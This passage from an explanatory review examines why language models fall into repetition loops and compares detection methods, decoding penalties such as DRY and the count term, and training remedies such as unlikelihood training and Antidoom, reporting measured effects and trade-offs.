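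They explain why loops persist by a V-shaped attention pattern, in which the model attends mostly to the first few tokens of the context and the last 128 or so. Once a loop fills the recent part, the attention that normally keeps the text coherent falls on copies of the same passage, which makes another copy more likely. However, the V shape also appears in normal writing, so it can't by itself explain why a loop starts. They also didn't test whether changing the attention would end the loop. Blocking attention to the earlier copies, much as Crosbie and Shutova did with induction heads, would test this directly.

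### An early warning

If the vectors change before the words repeat, a program could detect a loop in advance. Duan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to give each sentence i a score xᵢ, which is higher when its vector resembles those inside loops. They then kept a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal traces. A single high score has little effect on S, but a run of them raises it. The alarm goes off when S stays above a threshold for three to five sentences, depending on the model.

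Across eight models, this procedure detected 64% to 76% of statement loops an average of 37 to 51 sentences before they began. It also raised a false alarm in 24% to 34% of normal traces. The threshold was at least 1.2 times the highest total in 50 normal traces. A new trace of the same kind should exceed even that highest total only about once in 51 cases, so either the normal traces in the test must have differed from those used to set the threshold, or the procedure must have differed from its description.

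The test sets contained equal numbers of looping and normal traces, which makes the method look more reliable than it would be if loops were rare. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it detected 74% of looping traces and wrongly flagged 24% of normal ones. If 5% of 1,000 traces looped, it would correctly flag 37 and wrongly flag 228, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct. That might be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a further check, but not if it cuts the answer short.

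### Comparing the two explanations

The two studies largely agree on how a loop develops. The model has no good next step, restates its earlier reasoning in different words, and then repeats itself exactly with growing confidence. The studies disagree about the cause. Pipis and colleagues attribute loops to errors in learning. Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between looping and either model size or distillation, so they attribute loops to the way models generate text.

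Their own figures partly contradict this. At T = 0.6, the total loop rate of the R1-Distill-Qwen models fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion, which matches the trend that Pipis and colleagues found. In the Qwen3 family, statement loops fell from 10.4% at 8 billion parameters to 4.3% at 32 billion, but numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. Comparing models across families hides such trends because their training also differs. One distilled model, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, looped less than the ordinary Qwen3-8B (15% against 29%), so distillation doesn't always increase looping.

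The learning account seems better supported for the start of statement loops, since the teacher escaped from the point where the student got stuck. It explains less about numerical loops, which also affect models that rarely repeat sentences. The attention account concerns what happens once there is repeated text to copy, and the teacher's failure at the second point is consistent with it. So far the strongest causal evidence for learning errors comes from the star puzzle, and nobody knows how much of the looping in large models works the same way.

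### Loops in other tasks and newer models

Most of the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, but later reports describe loops in newer models and outside mathematics. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B's traces became more repetitive as they grew longer and were most repetitive on the tasks where the model did worst. *AgentVQA* (2026) quotes a trace in which GLM-4.1V-Thinking, describing a video, kept adding "another triangle next to the circle and the triangle".

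The format of the output also affects how often models loop. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) reports that under default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 0% of outputs when prompted for prose and 21% when prompted for structured output. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 7% and 16%. In tests of agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one unnamed model made an identical tool call at least three turns in a row in 12.4% of its runs. Another model mostly got stuck on a plan that had already failed.

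Counts of exact repeats can miss loops in larger models. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes models with 26 and 31 billion parameters in which changes to the network suppressed most exact repetition but couldn't supply missing facts. On hard factual questions, the models still corrected themselves without end. One spent thousands of tokens on the title of a single television episode and at one point wrote "I am looping".

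Some developers now treat loops as a defect to remove through training. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-language models, warns that loops become more frequent at low temperature and that a single loop can stall an agent's task. All six Jais 3 models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, went through an extra training stage to counter loops, following a recipe called Antidoom. Among the K2 Horizon models, on which Jais 3 builds, only the small ones had gone through such a stage.

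## Trials of ways to reduce repetition

Jais 3's developers trained their models to avoid loops, but the oldest remedies change only how the decoder picks each token. These remedies take little compute and work on any model whose logits the software can adjust, but they can't easily distinguish a loop from repetition the user needs.

### Penalties on tokens that have already appeared

*CTRL* (2019) introduced the repetition penalty, which divides the logit of every token already generated by a constant θ. With greedy decoding, a θ of about 1.2 gave a good balance between accuracy and variety. But dividing a negative logit moves it closer to zero and so makes the token more likely. Later software therefore multiplies negative logits:

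z′ = z / θ if z ≥ 0, and z′ = z · θ if z < 0

OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, gives the formula for two penalties that subtract instead:

z′ = z − c · (frequency penalty) − (presence penalty, if c > 0)

Here c is the number of times the model has already sampled the token. The frequency penalty grows with every use, while the presence penalty stays the same after the first. OpenAI suggests values of 0.1 to 1 for a mild effect and warns that raising them to as much as 2 can noticeably lower quality.

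Suppose a model writing a program has used the variable "total" eight times, and the next token has to be "total" again. "total" has a logit of 15, and "subtotal", which the program never defines, has a logit of 12. All other tokens have negligible probability.

| Setting | Logit of "total" | Probability of "total" |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15 | 95.3% |
| Presence penalty of 1 | 14 | 88.1% |
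| Repetition penalty, θ = 1.2 | 12.5 | 62.2% |
| Repetition penalty, θ = 1.3 | 11.5 | 38.7% |
| Frequency penalty of 0.5 | 11 | 26.9% |

In the last two rows, greedy decoding writes "subtotal" and the program fails.

*Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) measured another flaw in the repetition penalty. The penalty's effect depends on where a model's logits sit relative to zero, which is arbitrary because adding the same number to every logit changes no probability. If the two logits above were 2 and −1 instead of 15 and 12, "total" would still start at 95.3%, but θ = 1.3 would lower it only to 92.7%. Hollows ran five models twice each, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. At θ = 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the greedy tokens differed between the two runs, while none differed with a presence penalty.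 A repetition penalty setting that works well on one model may therefore be far too strong on another.

Hollows also had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON, a data format that repeats the same brackets, commas and quotation marks. The model produced valid output for 97% of 200 specifications without a penalty, 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3. Programming suffered more than JSON at θ = 1.1, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. The share of test problems the model solved fell from 59% without a penalty to 47%.

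### Why a fixed penalty can fail to end a loop

Even a penalty that damages code may be too weak to stop a loop. If a loop has raised the next token's probability to 99.99%, a presence penalty of 1 lowers it only to 99.97%, although the same penalty lowered the probability of "total" by seven percentage points.

Nucleus sampling makes this worse, because with p = 0.9 it discards every alternative once the top token's probability reaches 90%. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* calculates that a presence penalty of 1 raises this threshold to 96.1% and a penalty of 3 raises it to 99.45%. The researchers put up to 200 copies of a passage into the context of eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. In ten of them, with p = 0.9 and a presence penalty of 1, between 77% and 100% of the passages had no alternative left at any position, so the model could not have left the loop.

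A frequency penalty that counts the whole context grows each time a word is repeated, and at 0.5 it stopped the repetition in every passage. But it also grows for words that have to be repeated. On prompts for lists, tables and other structured output, Llama-3.1-8B normally produced 66.1% of the items requested, but 43.3% with a frequency penalty of only 0.1.

### Penalising only exact continuations

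DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises a token only if it would extend an exact repeat. Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and several open-source programs for running models adopted it before Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, published a controlled evaluation. At each step, the decoder looks for earlier passages that match the end of the current text. If the longest match that token v would extend is n tokens long, v loses:

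penalty = λ · β^(n − L), if n ≥ L

Weidmann and colleagues used λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2. Suppose the context contains "she had toast with honey" and now ends in "he had toast with". Counting each word as a token, the match "had toast with" has a length of 3, so "honey" loses 0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4 logits, which divides its odds by about 4. After a match of 8 tokens, the penalty is 0.8 × 1.75⁶, or about 23 logits, which divides the odds by about 10 billion. If the earlier text were "The shop next door sells honey", nothing would match and "honey" would receive no penalty, so DRY does not reduce contextual entrainment from a single mention like this.

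Certain tokens, called sequence breakers, interrupt DRY's matching and never receive a penalty. By default they are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. DRY does not penalise a variable name at the start of a new line, because no match can reach back across the line break. In a test on tables and dialogue, DRY penalised a token the format required at 1.2% of steps with the breakers and 28.4% without them.

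The main evaluation covered three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which wrote up to 256 tokens at T = 1. Weidmann and colleagues measured how often a new token extended an exact repeat of at least four or at least eight tokens:

| Method | At least 4 tokens | At least 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.4% | 6.9% |
| Random penalties, as often as DRY's | 12.1% | 6.9% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% | 6.4% |
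| Frequency penalty | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DRY | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| Ban on repeating any four tokens | 4.3% | 0% |

Weidmann and colleagues call the first column a loop rate, but it also counts harmless repeats, such as a name with a title. It counts exactly the events that DRY makes less likely, so it was almost certain to drop. The average length of text before a loop rose only from 100 to 107 tokens with DRY, compared with 137 with the repetition penalty. However, people judging outputs from Qwen2.5-7B preferred DRY's for avoiding loops 48% of the time and the unpenalised ones 7% of the time.

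DRY appeared to reduce accuracy and speed only slightly. Llama-3-70B solved 92.1% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K without a penalty and 92.0% with DRY, compared with 88.4% with the repetition penalty and 81.2% with the ban on repeated four-token strings. DRY added less than 3% to the computing time of a 3-billion-parameter model, even with a context of 128,000 tokens.

### What DRY costs on harder tasks

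*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* tested DRY on harder mathematics and on requests for verbatim repetition, such as writing out a given paragraph three times. The table also shows a new penalty from the same study, the count term, used in place of DRY:

| Task and model | No penalty | DRY | Count term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 94.4% | 91.9% | 93.8% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 83.4% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
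| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 83.0% | 68.8% | 83.2% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| Requested repetition, Qwen3-4B | 78.8% | 18.1% | 47.5% |
| Requested repetition, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0% | 10.6% | 38.8% |

Derivations constantly reuse expressions, and DRY starts to penalise this repetition after a match of two tokens. In one case, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave its final answer as (a + 5)(a + 2). Weidmann and colleagues limited DRY to the last 1,024 tokens, compared with 4,096 here, but that explains only part of the difference in results. With the shorter range, Qwen3-4B still scored 9.2 points below its unpenalised result on MATH-500. Their 70-billion-parameter model may also be more robust.

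A second problem is that the breakers that protect formatting also limit the penalty on some loops. In a loop of short JSON records, a colon or quotation mark may come every few tokens. If the longest stretch without a breaker is six tokens, no match can exceed five tokens, and the penalty never exceeds 0.8 × 1.75³ = 4.3 logits, however often the record repeats. In all 199 loops that continued despite DRY in free writing by six models, the longest stretch without a breaker was at most seven tokens.

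The count term grows with the number of repeats instead of their length. If the last 24 tokens have already occurred c times followed by a given token, and c is at least 2, the term subtracts 0.8 × 3^(c − 2) from that token's logit. The penalty is therefore 0.8 after two earlier occurrences and 21.6 after five. Breakers don't interrupt the count. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 319 loops ran to the length limit without a penalty, 150 with DRY, one with the count term alone, and none with both. However, four of the five models produced more of the requested items with DRY than with the count term alone.

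### Penalising repeats during training

Decoding penalties have become less necessary as training has improved. According to *LZ Penalty* (2025), the leading chat models largely no longer needed them, even under greedy decoding.

An early attempt to train repetition away came from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*. Ordinary training only rewards the right next token. Unlikelihood training adds a loss for every other token that already occurs in the context:

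added loss = −Σ log(1 − P(c))

The sum runs over the distinct earlier tokens c, except the correct next token. An earlier token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01. Because the correct token is exempt, the model isn't penalized for repeating a variable name where the training program repeats it. A decoder can't make this exemption because it has no access to the correct token.

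Applying the unlikelihood loss to single tokens reduced repeated four-token strings under greedy decoding by 36%. Welleck and colleagues then had the model write its own continuations and applied the loss to tokens in repeated strings, which brought the reduction to 97%. These updates alternate with ordinary training, according to *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021). *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) points out that the loss for single tokens can raise the probability of irrelevant words and doesn't always lower the probability of each earlier token.

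### Antidoom

Antidoom, a method that Liquid AI published in July 2026, changes far fewer predictions. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* attributes loops in small language models, which the company develops, to a combination of three causes. When a model is uncertain, it falls back on tokens that training has made too probable, such as "Wait". Self-reinforcement and low temperature then keep the loop going.

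The evidence for the overly probable tokens is weak. In about 20,000 loops from an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, the most common first token was "the", at 11.4%, followed by "So" at 4.5% and "Alternatively" at 3.2%. But "the" is common in all text, so these shares mean little without knowing how often each token usually appears. The five most common first tokens also account for only 24% of the loops.

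The method itself doesn't depend on that explanation:

1. The model answers hard mathematics and coding prompts at low temperature, and a program looks for passages that repeat at least four times, with the copies together covering at least 60 characters.
2. The program finds where the first repeat begins. In the trace about divisibility by 22, this would be the first token of the second "7 + 6 + 4 = 17". That token becomes the rejected one.
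3. The model's own most probable alternatives at that position, up to 20 of them after filtering, become the preferred tokens.
4. Training raises the preferred tokens relative to the rejected one at that position only, while a further term in the loss keeps the other logits close to their original values.

Using several alternatives prevents one overused token from replacing another. Liquid AI also limits how often the same token can be the rejected one, because reasoning suffers when "Wait" or "So" is suppressed too strongly. Training stops early, typically when the preferred tokens are more likely than the rejected ones in 35% of the examples, because longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. Even a successful round can expose other tokens that start loops, so Liquid AI recommends repeating the procedure.

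Liquid AI reports that its own training method reduced loops from 10.2% to 1.4% of answers for the early LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9% to 1% for Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Benchmark scores also rose, which the company attributes entirely to the reduction in loops because the training contains no new mathematics or code. Applying the same training at random positions in normal answers would test that claim.

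Before Antidoom training, the LFM2.5 checkpoint scored better at higher temperatures, but afterwards it did best near greedy decoding. Higher temperatures may therefore have helped the original checkpoint mainly by preventing loops. *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* reports that the released model went through a similar training stage, and *Jais 3* used the same objective and optimiser settings for all six of its models.

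### Retraining a 27-billion-parameter model

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, tried several remedies on a much larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, which they had converted to read and write single bytes. The conversion shrank the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384, and a Chinese character now takes three tokens. After the conversion, 46% of the model's answers contained a repeated string of eight units, compared with 6% for an unnamed commercial model. Under a stricter definition, which required a loop or a whole repeated sentence, the rate was 4% to 6%.

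Prompting failed because the model did not follow a writing guide in its system prompt. Presence and frequency penalties also failed, but this is weak evidence about ordinary models because the tested model generates bytes. There are only 256 byte values, and every common one appears within a few steps, so the penalties lower the scores of all the common bytes together.

Further training on clean text seemed to help. After training on 200 long prompts with clean continuations, repetition on a long Chinese task fell from 20% to 0%. Repetition on English agent tasks fell from 2 in 10 samples to 1 in 10 after training on 513 long Chinese examples, but that difference could easily be chance. The drop to 0% may not be much stronger evidence. If it also came from ten samples, a model that still repeated itself 20% of the time would have about an 11% chance of producing ten clean answers.

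Preference training failed in two runs, one with 169 pairs and one with 218. With 218 pairs, the model favoured the clean answer only 37.5% of the time, and repetition increased.

Larger runs reduced repetition but had side effects. With 4,460 pairs, the share of defective answers (repetitive or cut off at the length limit) fell from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems dropped from 97.7% to 80.7%. Training the model first on its own shortest correct answers and then on 7,004 pairs brought accuracy back to 92.7%. After a later round, only 0.2% of answers were defective, but the model had mostly stopped reasoning, with 211 of 252 reasoning traces shorter than 60 characters.

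Zhang and colleagues blame their choice of pairs, because the rejected answer was longer than the preferred one in 99% of them, so the model could learn to be brief instead of not to repeat itself. Chen and colleagues used 8,000 pairs to train models not to repeat tool calls, and their smallest model likewise seems to have learned to give up early. Antidoom avoids this problem because the two sides of each pair differ in a single token.

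### What each remedy changes and costs

| Remedy | What it changes | Cost in wanted copying | Cause or symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, presence and frequency penalties | Logits of all tokens already used | High at strong settings, especially in code and JSON | Symptom |
| DRY | Logits of tokens that extend an exact repeat | High for requested repetition and long derivations | Symptom |
| Count term | Logits of tokens that extend a frequent repeat | Low in mathematics, high for requested repetition | Symptom |
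| Unlikelihood training | The model's weights, using earlier tokens | Lower in principle, because needed repeats in the training text are exempt | Part of the cause |
| Antidoom | The model's weights, using tokens that start loops | Liquid AI gives no figures | Part of the cause |
| Training on clean long answers | The model's weights, using whole answers | Unclear | Possibly part of the cause, on very few samples |

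DITTO and GEAR also change the weights. Clipping an agent's history removes text the agent could copy. Switching off attention heads acts directly on the copying mechanism, but also makes the model worse at learning from examples.

For exact quotations or small edits to a long file, the safest decoding method is probably to apply no repetition penalty and use a program that stops the output if a long passage keeps recurring. Zhang and colleagues used such a program in earlier byte models. It ended an answer when repetition continued for 1,024 steps or the answer reached a length limit. An early version banned repeated bytes directly and intervened at 41% of steps, because short repeats are normal in English, formulas and code.

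Stopping a loop doesn't necessarily lead the model to the correct answer. On 198 difficult science questions, three versions of the program reduced the number without a usable answer from 77 to between 41 and 53, yet each version got 120 right. The model before conversion had got 170 right. In Liquid AI's tests, by contrast, scores rose as loops disappeared. Some loops evidently interrupt work that the model could have finished, while others start because it can't find a correct next step. Researchers could distinguish the two by restarting a model after Antidoom training from the points where it used to loop and counting how often its next step is correct, as Pipis and colleagues did with the student and teacher models.
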